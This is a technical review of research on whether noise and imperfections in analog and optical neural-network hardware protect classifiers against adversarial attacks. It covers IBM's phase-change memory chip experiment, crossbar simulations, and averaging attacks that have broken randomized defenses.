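Noise in an analog chip combines with a current by ordinary addition, so it doesn't change the average current. A mask combines with the secret through arithmetic that wraps around, such as XOR, so every result is equally likely whatever the secret is. The average contains no information about the secret only when this condition holds.

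A designer could not make a classifier's average output uninformative in this way, because a noisy network is useful only if the right label comes up more often than the others, which means the label frequencies have to depend on the picture. Cryptographic chips do not face this conflict, because masking only has to protect what leaks during the computation. The chip can recombine the shares before it returns the encrypted message.

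Analog noise therefore seems to be a form of hiding. This is an inference from how the two defenses work, and no published study appears to test it directly, but the usual definition of security for masking supports it. Duc and colleagues explain that a masked device is secure if its leakage allows no attack that would be impossible with black-box access, where an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who builds adversarial examples by querying a network already has that access. A perfectly masked network would give the same answers as an unmasked one, so it would be just as easy to fool through queries.

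An analog network has many sources of noise, but they do not combine the way shares do in masking. If a second layer contributes as much noise to the output as the first, the variance doubles and the attacker needs twice as many queries. Adding a second share squares the number. In the example, which starts at 100 measurements, doubling gives 200 and squaring gives 10,000.

Lammie and colleagues' conclusion that analog noise is an effective defense is compatible with this, since hiding also works against attackers who cannot collect enough measurements. They could need many, because a slight change to the input may barely change the output. If the output changes by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, measuring that change takes on the order of 10,000 queries. A useful classifier's average output must differ between pictures of a cat and a dog, but it could stay almost constant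 under small changes to either picture. Averaging would then give the attacker accurate measurements of a network that is hard to fool even without noise.

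## Attacks tested on a phase-change memory chip

Most of the evidence that analog hardware makes networks harder to fool comes from simulations. The main exception is an IBM experiment by Lammie and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. They describe it as the first test of the idea on a real chip based on phase-change memory. The experiment supports their claim that the chip is harder to fool than digital hardware, but gives much less support to the idea that unpredictable noise is the reason.

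### The chip

IBM calls the chip the HERMES Project Chip. Each of its 64 cores contains a crossbar of 256 by 256 weights, so the chip holds up to 4,194,304 weights (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022, *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*). A phase-change device stores a value in a small piece of material that conducts well where it is crystalline and poorly where it is glassy. The chip uses four devices per weight, two for positive values and two for negative ones.

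To write a weight, the chip sends a current pulse through a device, reads the result and adjusts the next pulse. It stops once the value is within 5 units of the target, or after 30 attempts. The scale runs to 80 with one device and to 160 with two.

Le Gallo and colleagues measured how accurate the multiplications were afterwards. They wrote random weights to every core, sent in 2,048 random inputs, and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. The difference between these fitted weights and the intended ones is a fixed error. The remaining error in the outputs includes read noise, but also voltage drop and distortion in the converters.

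With one device per weight, the fixed error accounted for nearly all of the total error. With two devices per weight, the fixed error was smaller and the remaining error became noticeable. A simulation with only the fixed errors and 8-bit rounding came close to the chip's real accuracy at classifying images. This suggests that most of the harmful error in these tests was fixed, so averaging would not remove it. Lammie and colleagues programmed the chip with a newer method that directly minimizes the error in the multiplications, so the proportion of fixed error may have been different in their experiment.

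### Training a network to tolerate errors

A normally trained network loses accuracy when engineers transfer it to a chip like this. In hardware-aware training, they add random errors to the weights while the network is learning, so that it learns weights that still work when slightly wrong. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, used this kind of training to transfer image classifiers to phase-change devices with no appreciable loss of accuracy. *Hardware aware training for large scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* examined the approach in more kinds of networks, including recurrent networks and transformers.

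This training also makes networks harder to fool. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a significant improvement even when designers have limited knowledge of the hardware flaws the network will meet. In *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained networks with noise measured on prototype resistive-memory chips. This improved robustness by up to 6% against attacks built on a substitute network. They tested the attacks in software, using random errors drawn from the measurements, because the prototypes were too small to run the networks.

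An experiment on a chip therefore has to separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of the training. Lammie and colleagues first trained a small image classifier, a version of ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They then retrained it with random weight errors whose standard deviation, 0.08, came from measurements of the hardware. To separate the two effects, they tested the retrained network on ordinary digital hardware as well as on the chip.

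### Three attacks on five platforms

Lammie and colleagues compared five versions of the classifier. One ran on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights. Another ran on the chip model, a statistical simulation of the IBM chip with random errors that matched its measured programming, read and output noise.

| Platform | Random errors | Where they built the adversarial inputs | Accuracy on normal images |
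|---|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | None | Same platform | 88.42% |
| Retrained network in software | None | Same platform | 87.80% |
| Retrained network on the digital accelerator | None | Same platform | 86.56% |
| Retrained network on the chip model | Simulated | Same platform | 84.85% |
| Retrained network on the chip | Real | Chip model | 84.31% |

The tests used three attacks. PGD follows the gradient. Square makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. OnePixel changes only one or a few pixels. Square and OnePixel do not use gradients, so they can expose defenses that make the gradient useless without making the network any harder to fool.

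For each attack, Lammie and colleagues increased the number of steps and the size of the permitted change together, and plotted the attack success rate as a curve. They stopped where the changes became large enough that a person might label the image differently. In a separate software check on the undefended network, a PGD attack with only two steps succeeded on about 85% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and OnePixel with three pixels succeeded on about 65%.

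All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip. The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network in software and then the digital accelerator. Part of the chip's advantage over the original network therefore came from retraining and rounding, which do not require analog hardware. The gap between the chip and the digital accelerator is the fairest measure of what the analog hardware added, since both ran the same retrained network.

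Even that comparison favors the chip, because the attacker had direct access to the digital accelerator but only to a model of the chip. The model matched the chip's programming noise on average but did not reproduce the particular errors in the chip's weights. The main chip test therefore measured robustness against an attacker who knows the design well but does not have the chip.

Lammie and colleagues attacked the chip model itself directly, which avoids this problem, and the success rates were similarly low. But the attacker had to work with noisy gradients. The preprint's methods describe testing the finished inputs ten times, but do not mention averaging over repeated passes while building them. Lammie and colleagues also ran the attacks with a standard software library's default settings, apart from the two quantities they varied. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages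 over many draws of the noise at each step, was already a well-known attack on randomized models. PGD does some averaging because each step uses a new draw of the noise, but an attack with only a few steps gains little from this.

### Attacks with the chip in the loop

Lammie and colleagues also ran a hardware-in-the-loop attack, assuming an attacker with full access to the chip. They used PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 test images, 100 from each class.

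PGD needs a gradient, but the chip cannot calculate one, and the attacker does not know the chip's exact weights. Lammie and colleagues estimated the weights by sending 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and finding the weights that best fit the outputs, much as Le Gallo and colleagues had done. At each step of the attack, they ran the image on the chip and recorded the inputs to every layer and the final scores. They put these values and the estimated weights into a digital copy of the network, calculated the gradient there, and used it to change the image.

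The fit is itself a form of averaging. Each output depends on 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements are far more than the minimum needed to determine them, and random errors partly cancel. Suppose that each output contains independent noise with standard deviation σ and that the inputs have a typical size s. Measuring one weight once, with an input of size s, would give an error of about σ/s. By the standard formula for least-squares fitting, the error in each fitted weight is about

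σ / (s√(2,000 − 256)) ≈ σ / (42s)

which is 42 times smaller. Fluctuations in the weights themselves cancel less well, because all 256 contribute noise to every output. If they are independent, the fit leaves an error of about 40% of a typical fluctuation.

The attacker in this test therefore had a fairly good estimate of the chip's average weights. The recorded layer inputs and final scores still came from single noisy passes, and the preprint describes no averaging of them. The fit did not help OnePixel, which uses only the scores.

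Adversarial inputs built on the chip fooled it more often than those built on a model of the chip, so the main test had underestimated what an attacker with access to the chip can do. These attacks still succeeded less often on the chip than on the digital accelerator. Earlier simulations had been less favorable to analog hardware. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reviews work in which giving attackers access to the hardware significantly reduced the gain in robustness.

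The remaining gap between the chip and the accelerator has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. The network on the chip may be harder to fool, even on average, or the attack may still have been too weak because it relied on single noisy passes and on approximate gradients for operations such as rounding. The experiment also used few images. A success rate of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Lammie and colleagues used the same images in every comparison, which reduces the problem, but small differences between their curves may still not mean much.

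The sample was small because the attack was slow. The chip normally processes several images at once, each at a different layer, but an attacker cannot use it this way because each version of the image depends on the chip's response to the previous one. The stored weights drift while the attack runs, so the attacker may have to repeat the fit.

### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Lammie and colleagues ran the chip model with one source of error at a time to find out which kinds of error protect the network. Each error affected either the weights or the outputs of the crossbars, and either changed with each use or was fixed when the weights were written. To compare the kinds fairly, the researchers adjusted the size of each error until all of them reduced accuracy by the same amount.

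The table gives the standard deviation needed for three of these reductions. Weight and output errors use different scales, so only the fresh and fixed versions of the same error are comparable.

| Kind of error | 1-point loss of accuracy | 5-point loss | 20-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fresh | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| Weights, fixed | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.252 |
| Outputs, fresh | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.665 |
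| Outputs, fixed | 0.279 | 0.389 | 0.631 |

Fresh and fixed errors of about the same size reduced accuracy by about the same amount. At a 5-point loss of accuracy, PGD succeeded about equally often with either kind, and Lammie and colleagues concluded that whether the errors are fresh or fixed has a negligible influence on robustness.

This result fits poorly with the view that unpredictability protects the network. If unpredictability were the main source of protection, fresh noise should have worked better than fixed errors, which leave the attacker no noise to average out.

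The conclusions from this simulation depend on whether its fixed errors stayed the same while the attacker built the input and during the tests. Lammie and colleagues say that the model draws these errors only once, but they repeated each test ten times, and it is unclear from the preprint whether the repeats used new ones. If the errors stayed the same, the attacked network was completely deterministic, and its robustness must have come from how the errors changed the network. Averaging could not remove it, but the protection would not depend on analog hardware, since a digital chip could run a network with the same errors.

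If each repeat drew new errors, the attacker in effect built an input on one simulated chip and tested it on others. In that case, the fixed errors protected the network because they differed between chips. They would not hinder an attacker who builds the input on the same chip that will classify it.

The comparison was a simulation with one attack, which according to the preprint did not average over passes. Averaging might help an attacker against fresh noise but not against fixed errors, in which case fresh noise would be the weaker protection.

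The size of the error did matter, and so did what Lammie and colleagues call its type, meaning whether its effect depends on the input. The chip multiplies a weight error by the input, so the error has little effect when the input is small, while output noise is the same size for any input. At the same loss of accuracy, output noise protected the network better against all three attacks than weight noise did. When the researchers mixed the two kinds while keeping the accuracy loss near 5 points, attacks succeeded more often as the share of weight noise increased. The real chip, which has both kinds, was between the two extremes.

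Lammie and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of error and consider its location in the circuit unimportant. But in their simulations, all weight errors depended on the input and no output errors did, so the results cannot show whether type or location was responsible.

Larger noise makes the network more robust but less accurate. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness only with a standard deviation of at least 0.125, which lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points also improved robustness, but much less. The chip was 4.1 points less accurate than the original network in software and 2.3 points less accurate than the digital accelerator.

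### Larger networks and the case for the chip

The chip is too small for most modern networks, so Lammie and colleagues tested two larger ones on the chip model. The first classifies images from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. It identified 57.66% of the test images correctly on the chip model and 58.27% on the digital accelerator. All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip model.

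The second network was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as fit on the chip. Its task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 86.20% for the original model in software, 82.69% on the digital accelerator and 81.96% on the chip model. Lammie and colleagues used a gradient-based attack that replaces words while trying to preserve the meaning of the sentence. It succeeded less often on the chip model than on the digital accelerator over a range of settings.

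In the RoBERTa test, the simulated noise interfered with a second kind of attack, but a human reader would have spotted many of the altered sentences. Small changes to a text are easier to notice than small changes to an image, and some of the sentences were barely readable. One that originally described a statue outside a cathedral began "OutsideBeyond streets landmark will find found some monument".

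Lammie and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated defenses may be more effective than the chip's own noise, but point out that, unlike the noise, these defenses need extra computation or changes to how engineers train and deploy the network.

Lammie and colleagues also stress that an attacker with the chip in the loop has to know the inputs to every layer. The chip's own software supplied these in the laboratory, but an outsider would have to probe the circuit or infer them from a side channel such as power use. Even then, the resulting adversarial inputs would be tailored to one chip, and they consider such inputs useless for attacking many chips at once.

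Their own main test weakens this last argument. The inputs in that test were generated using a statistical model that did not include the chip's individual errors, and they fooled the chip about as often as they fooled the model. An attacker could therefore prepare inputs without access to any particular chip and expect some of them to work on many chips, although the hardware-in-the-loop attack succeeded more often.

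Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as devices improve, and better training may reduce the accuracy loss even on existing chips. Le Gallo and colleagues ran a different version of ResNet-9 on the same type of chip, and it reached 92.81% accuracy, less than one percentage point below its accuracy in software. They had trained it with twice the expected programming noise, plus random errors at the crossbar outputs. Nobody appears to have tested how easy that network is to fool, so it is unclear whether a network can tolerate the chip's noise this well and still be protected by it.

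### Attacks on optical hardware

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on another analog in-memory computing chip. Two earlier groups attacked neural networks that compute with light, and their results show that an attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the hardware.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, built a classifier from a laser, four liquid-crystal screens and a camera. The first screen displays the image, the other three act as the network's layers, and the answer is whichever of three regions on the camera receives the most light. Their computer model of the optics was very accurate. In one test with three handwritten digits, it and the real device both classified 95% of the images correctly.

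Chen and colleagues then used the model to calculate which pixels to change. The changes reduced accuracy from 98% to 44% for digits and from 97% to 72% for pictures of clothing. These figures appear to come from the model, but the team also tried some of the altered images on the real device. It classified both a 1 and a 7 as a 2, as predicted. For clothing, the altered images weakened the correct answer without always changing it. The study did not examine noise, but it shows that an attacker with a good enough model can fool analog hardware without using the hardware to build the inputs.

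The second group made the hardware difficult to model. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) added an optical processor to an image classifier. The processor sends light through a scattering material, which multiplies the input by a large, unknown random matrix. To compute a gradient, an attacker has to bypass the processor or substitute a different random matrix.

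In tests with the real processor on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the classifier was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate under PGD attacks than the same kind of network without the optical layer. Cappelli and colleagues attribute this to the unknown matrix rather than to noise. The matrix stays the same between uses, so it is more like the programming errors on IBM's chip than like read noise.

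An attacker with access to the processor can estimate the matrix, but a precise estimate takes a long time. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 values, Cappelli and colleagues report that the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach an error of 32% and 19 hours to reach 8%. Reducing the error to a quarter takes 16 times as long, which is consistent with the square-root law. The defender can also switch to a new random matrix before the attacker has finished, which requires retraining only the last part of the network.

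In a follow-up study, *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the optical processor to nine networks already trained to resist adversarial examples, and all nine became more robust. They also simulated attackers who had an estimate of the matrix, and even the best available estimates removed only part of the protection.

They also removed the parts of the defense one at a time to see which ones mattered. Against gradient attacks, the protection came from the hidden matrix and the unusual training method it requires. Against Square, which needs no gradient, the improvement did not depend on any part of the optical system. Retraining the ordinary digital output layer on normal images gave the same benefit, and they could not explain why.

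## Simulated attacks on analog hardware

In a simulation, researchers choose how much the attacker knows about the hardware. The largest reported gains in robustness come from simulations in which the attacker ignores the hardware. In one of these studies, most of the gain disappeared when the attacker had an accurate model of the hardware.

### Attackers who ignore the hardware

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three image classifiers on crossbars of resistive memory, a type of non-volatile memory (NVM), which keeps its contents without power. They trained a small neural network on detailed circuit simulations to predict each column's output current from the voltages and conductances. Its predictions accounted for wire resistance and for devices that do not follow Ohm's law exactly. On the most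 distorted of their three crossbars, output currents were on average 26% too low.

The attacks used 30 steps of PGD and could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on digital hardware and on the most distorted crossbar.

| Images | Digital, no attack | Crossbar, no attack | Digital, attacked | Crossbar, attacker ignores it | Crossbar, attacker has a matching model |
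|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 88.34% | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42% | 55.48% | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet | 69.56% | 62.50% | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

The attacker who ignored the crossbar knew every weight but calculated gradients as if the network ran on exact digital hardware. Against this attacker, the crossbar raised accuracy by 35.34, 22.69 and 9.90 percentage points on the three image datasets.

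The gains were large only for very small changes to the image. When the attacker could change each pixel by 2/255, the gain on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.71 points, and the crossbar classified only 17% of the images correctly. The gain also depended on the amount of distortion. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 classifier did slightly worse on the least distorted crossbar, whose outputs were 7% too low on average, than on digital hardware.

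A much simpler defense, rounding each color value in the image to 4 bits on digital hardware, worked as well as the crossbar against an attacker who ignored the defense. It raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by 35.65 points and lowered accuracy on normal images less than the crossbar did. Rounding is completely predictable, so a gain of this size is no evidence that unpredictable noise protects the network. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee and Panda, 2020) also reported gains of more than 10 to 20% from crossbar imperfections, using a different family of networks.

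### Attackers with a model of the hardware

Roy and colleagues then simulated a hardware-in-the-loop attack. The attacker ran each version of the image through a simulated crossbar but calculated the gradient as if the arithmetic had been exact. When the attacker's crossbar model matched the target's, this attack reduced the gains to 9.20, 3.95 and 0.40 percentage points, the last of which is four images out of 1,000.

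The attack worked because the simulated distortion, like programming noise, is fixed. It depends only on the circuit's voltages, conductances and resistances, so the same image always produces the same outputs, and an attacker targeting the crossbar has no noise to average out. The remaining 9 points on CIFAR-10 could mean that the distorted network is harder to fool, or only that the attacker's gradients were approximate. The study does not separate these explanations.

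Attackers who could only query the network also did much better when they queried the hardware they were attacking. In one attack, they trained substitute networks to imitate the target's scores and built adversarial inputs on the substitutes. The CIFAR-10 classifier on the most distorted crossbar was 30.35% accurate when the substitutes were trained on scores from digital hardware, but only 1.27% accurate when they were trained on the crossbar's own scores. The digital version was still 18.91% accurate when attacked with substitutes trained on its own scores. It is unclear why the crossbar did so much worse.

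The results were similar for Square, an attack that needs no gradients. After 1,000 queries to a digital copy, the classifier's accuracy was 9% on digital hardware and 71% on the crossbar. In a second test, the attacker queried the same crossbar that would classify the altered image, with 30 queries but larger changes to the image. Accuracy was 66.6% on the crossbar, slightly lower than the 67.5% on digital hardware.

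An attack based on an inaccurate model of the hardware can be weaker than one that ignores the hardware. Against the least distorted crossbar, PGD reduced accuracy to 17.56% when the attacker ignored the hardware, but only to 43.45% when the attacker used a model of the most distorted crossbar. Manufacturers could therefore gain some protection by keeping hardware details secret, as long as attackers cannot measure the chip themselves.

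### Networks that already resist attacks

The most effective common defense is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) combined this training with two of the crossbars from the earlier study. The attacker ignored the hardware in every test.

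The crossbars improved accuracy under Square by 20 to 30% for the largest image changes, 16/255 per pixel. They improved it under PGD by 5 to 10%, but only when the attack changed pixels by more than the training examples had. Against weaker attacks, the crossbars' own errors lowered accuracy overall.

Adversarial training also made the networks more sensitive to those errors. On the more distorted crossbar, normally trained networks lost an average of 6.4 points of accuracy on normal images, while adversarially trained ones lost 10.3. Tao and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where adversarially trained networks amplify internal errors more.

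A designer willing to lose that much accuracy could use stronger adversarial training instead. The table compares the two options for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, using attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Changes used in training | Hardware | Normal images | Under PGD | Under Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/255 | Digital | 84.55% | 16.20% | 57.14% |
| Up to 2/255 | Crossbar | 75.98% | 27.79% | 63.75% |
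| Up to 6/255 | Digital | 75.22% | 37.69% | 58.77% |

The crossbar and the stronger training reduced accuracy on normal images by about the same amount, but the stronger training gave almost 10 points more protection against PGD. The crossbar did 5 points better against Square, though only because the attacker queried a digital copy. In the earlier study, the crossbar's advantage against Square disappeared when the attacker queried the crossbar itself.

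Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar's distortion with random noise that had the same average and standard deviation in each layer. The noise gave at most 4.85 points of protection, while the crossbar gave up to 11.59. Most of the crossbar's benefit in these tests therefore came from the particular way it changes the network, which random noise of the same size does not reproduce.

### Training for faulty devices

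*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* examines memristors (resistive memory devices) that are stuck in their off state. The researchers simulated a small network with 32 hidden neurons that classifies pictures of clothing, and switched off 10% or 20% of its devices at random. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step:

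x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the network's error. The attacker calculated it for a flawless network, without knowing which devices were stuck.

Stuck devices alone made the network less accurate on normal images, although the difference shrank as the attack grew stronger. The researchers then trained a network with a different random 20% of its devices switched off at each training step. On faulty hardware, it was more accurate than the ordinary network, with or without an attack. The percentage switched off in training did not need to match the percentage of stuck devices. On hardware with 10% stuck devices, a network trained for 20% did better than one trained for 10%.

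The researchers think this training works like adding noise, which discourages a network from relying too much on any particular weight. But the trained network also performed better without an attack, so part of its advantage under attack may come from tolerating broken devices better. The attack was also weak, since it used only one step and targeted the wrong version of the network.

Stuck devices also cause fixed errors, so an attacker who found out which devices were stuck would again have a predictable target. The researchers note that finding this out might require physical access to the chip. They also warn that rewriting the weights often requires special equipment, so a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability after selling its chips may have to recall them.

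### Random faults from low voltage

Digital chips can produce fresh random errors when they run at too low a voltage, because signals travel more slowly and some calculations do not finish before the next clock tick. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) proposed using these errors to protect a hardware malware detector, a small neural network that recognizes malicious programs from the instructions they execute. They tested the detector's security by adding random faults in software.

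The attacker sees only the detector's verdicts, uses them to train a copy, and then uses the copy to design malware that escapes detection. Without faults, the copy agreed with the detector on 99.1% of programs. With a fault rate of 10%, agreement fell to 75.5%, while the detector lost only about 2% of its accuracy. If the attacker also had the detector's training data, the copy still agreed with the detector on 86.0% of programs.

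Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a detector with random faults can classify the same program differently on different runs. But a copy as accurate as the original detector would have agreed with the noisy one on at least 83% of programs, since when two detectors disagree about a program, at least one must be wrong. The faults therefore made the attacker's copy worse when the attacker had no access to the training data.

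The study did not test an attacker who submits each program several times and uses the most common verdict. Its theoretical analysis suggests that noise can't completely prevent copying. According to a theorem that Islam and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the best possible copy disagrees with the detector at a rate no more than twice the detector's worst error rate. If the detector never errs on more than 10% of programs, a copy can agree with it at least 80% of the time. More faults would lower this minimum, but they would also let more malware through. Islam and colleagues consider fault rates above 20% impractical.

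Real processors may not reach useful fault rates either. The highest rate listed for an Intel processor is one fault in 100,000 multiplications, and a 10% fault rate is 10,000 times higher. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the whole system.

### Queries to a simulated optical processor

The optical defense of Cappelli and colleagues also relies on a fixed change to the network, a large random matrix that the attacker does not know. They ran gradient attacks on the real optical processor but simulated it for attacks that only query the classifier. Hiding the matrix should not help against the query attacks, because they don't use gradients and so don't require knowing the matrix.

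The defense still helped. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the best attack always fooled the undefended classifier, but with the defense it succeeded on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. Much of the protection came from a step just before the optics that reduces each value to a single bit. This step lowered the best attack's success rate by about 20 points on its own and by 40 points when combined with the random matrix. Small changes to an image often leave all the bits the same, so the attacker gets little information from them. None of this involves noise, and ordinary digital hardware could do the same calculations.

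*ROPUST* by Cappelli and colleagues simulates gradient attacks, where the secrecy of the processor's matrix does matter. The defense held until the attacker's knowledge of the matrix reached a certain level and then failed abruptly, and even rough knowledge seemed to be enough to break it. The best available estimates of the matrix fell short of that level because the estimation method looks for a matrix that reproduces the processor's outputs, and several quite different matrices can do this almost equally well. A better method could therefore break the defense without any change to the hardware.

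*The Unlikely Hero* (2024) uses imperfections in optical accelerators to defend against a different kind of attack, in which the attacker flips bits in the stored weights instead of altering inputs.

### Averaging over simulated noise

Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, published an attack that uses EOT to average over simulated memristor noise. The attack targets privacy rather than causing misclassification. The attacker starts with the trained network and tries to reconstruct an image typical of one of its classes, such as a handwritten digit or a person's face. In a spiking network, each neuron sends a brief pulse whenever its accumulated input crosses a threshold.

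Sorrentino and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the closest real image of the same class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For handwritten digits, the score was 0.299 with one draw of the noise per step, 0.313 with 4 draws, and 0.326 with 20. Going from 1 draw to 20 improved the score by only 9%, while the computing time grew from 39 seconds to almost 13 minutes. Part of that improvement is unrelated to the hardware, since the draws also include the random process that turns an image into pulses.

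Simulating memristor hardware with its usual errors barely changed the score. For one digit, it was 0.368 in ordinary software and 0.360 on the simulated hardware. The effect of larger errors depended on where they occurred. Compared with the usual simulated hardware, extra noise in the weights reduced the score by 35.7%, while a fixed shift in the neurons' thresholds raised it by 51.8% and random noise in the thresholds by 34.5%. Deleting pulses at random left the score unchanged, although it reduced the network's accuracy from 95.9% to 70.2%, as much as the threshold shift did.

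Noise therefore does not always protect private data, and a loss of accuracy does not reliably indicate whether it does. The reduction from weight noise is the most favorable result for defenders, and Sorrentino and colleagues suggest exploring deliberate noise to protect privacy. But they used the same attack under all conditions, so it is unclear whether more averaging would recover what the weight noise hid. The results also do not carry over directly to adversarial examples, because reconstructing a typical image of a class is a different task from finding a small change that causes an error.

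A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses EOT to cause misclassification on real or simulated analog hardware.

### Limits of simulation

A simulated test covers only the errors built into the simulator. The crossbar model of Roy and colleagues, which Tao and colleagues also used, has no noise that changes between uses, so neither study can show how many repetitions an attacker would need to average such noise out. Sorrentino and colleagues included such noise, but took its size from a general model of resistive memory and did not check the results on a chip.

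Simulations also tend to give the attacker unrealistically good or bad knowledge of the hardware. If the attacker's model matches the simulated target, it reproduces the target exactly, which no model of a real chip can do. How much the model's accuracy matters depends on the hardware. In IBM's experiment, inputs built on a statistical model fooled the real chip about as often as they fooled the model. In Roy and colleagues' work, an attack that used the wrong crossbar model was weaker than one that ignored the hardware.

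Average accuracy can hide large differences between images. In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) simulated phase-change memory without any attack and sorted images by how sharply the network's error changes when the image changes slightly. In one test on CIFAR-100, hardware noise caused mistakes on 13.75% of the most sensitive tenth of images and 1.34% of the least sensitive tenth. If attackers can choose which image to alter, the average may overstate how well the hardware protects the network.

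Simulating analog hardware is much slower than using it, which limits the attacks that researchers can test. Roy and colleagues let the Square attack make up to 1,000 queries against the digital network, but only 30 against the simulated crossbar because each query took so long. An attacker with a real chip could make far more queries.

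## Gradient attacks on models with random components

Almost nobody has tried EOT on analog hardware, but researchers have used it against random defenses on digital networks since 2018. These defenses add randomness in software, for example by resizing each image at random or switching off random neurons. Most failed once someone attacked them properly. Averaging was often only part of the reason they failed, and in one recent case it left much of the protection in place.

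### Why a random gradient misleads an attack

For images, PGD usually uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, making the pixel slightly brighter or darker accordingly. If the network is random, each gradient is computed with one draw of the noise, but the network will use a different draw when it classifies the finished image. Suppose the noise in the gradient at some pixel is Gaussian, with a standard deviation ten times the size of the average gradient there. A single gradient then has the same sign as the average only 54% of the time.

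EOT uses a simple fact about averages. If L(x, r) is the network's error on image x with noise r, and E is the average over the noise, then

∇E[L(x, r)] = E[∇L(x, r)]

The attacker wants the gradient of the average error, which gives the direction in which that error rises fastest. This gradient equals the average of the individual gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The attacker can therefore estimate it by running the network several times with different random draws, calculating a gradient each time and taking the mean. In the example, averaging 100 gradients raises the chance of getting the right sign to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%.

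The attacker must be able to draw random values from the same distribution as the network, but does not need to know which values the network will use. The attacker must also compute the correct gradient for each draw, which has often been harder.

### Random defenses broken in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. A gradient can be useless because it is random, because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, or because a very long calculation makes it vanish or explode. The paper's attacks overcame six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

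The defense most like analog noise was stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons in every layer. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it in many steps, averaging ten gradients at each step. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.015 of the brightness range, and to zero at 0.031 (about 8/255).

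An altered image that fools the network on one draw of the noise might fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues also ran each altered image through the network ten times and counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong every time. Accuracy was still below 10% at the larger limit, so most of the images would have worked for an attacker with only one attempt.

Another defense resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, and the network still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and borders at every step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to zero. They again counted an image as a success only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

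They also argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. That is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the software, but it is less clearly true of a chip that the attacker can use only a limited number of times.

### BaRT and the problem of wrong gradients

Later defenses used much more randomness. BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), proposed in 2019, applies a random sequence of changes to each image, such as blurring, cropping, added noise and JPEG compression, with random settings for each change. Its designers reported accuracy under attack 24 times higher than that of earlier defenses, and no one broke it until three years later.

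Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. BaRT's accuracy was 88% without an attack, 52% under an attack like the one in the original evaluation, and 25% under a better one. Both attacks used EOT but calculated the individual gradients differently.

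Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so the original evaluation trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' derivatives instead. The imitations were often poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. Sitawarin and colleagues used exact derivatives wherever these existed. Even an attack that ignored the transformations when calculating the gradient did better than the attack that used the imitations, reducing accuracy to 36%.

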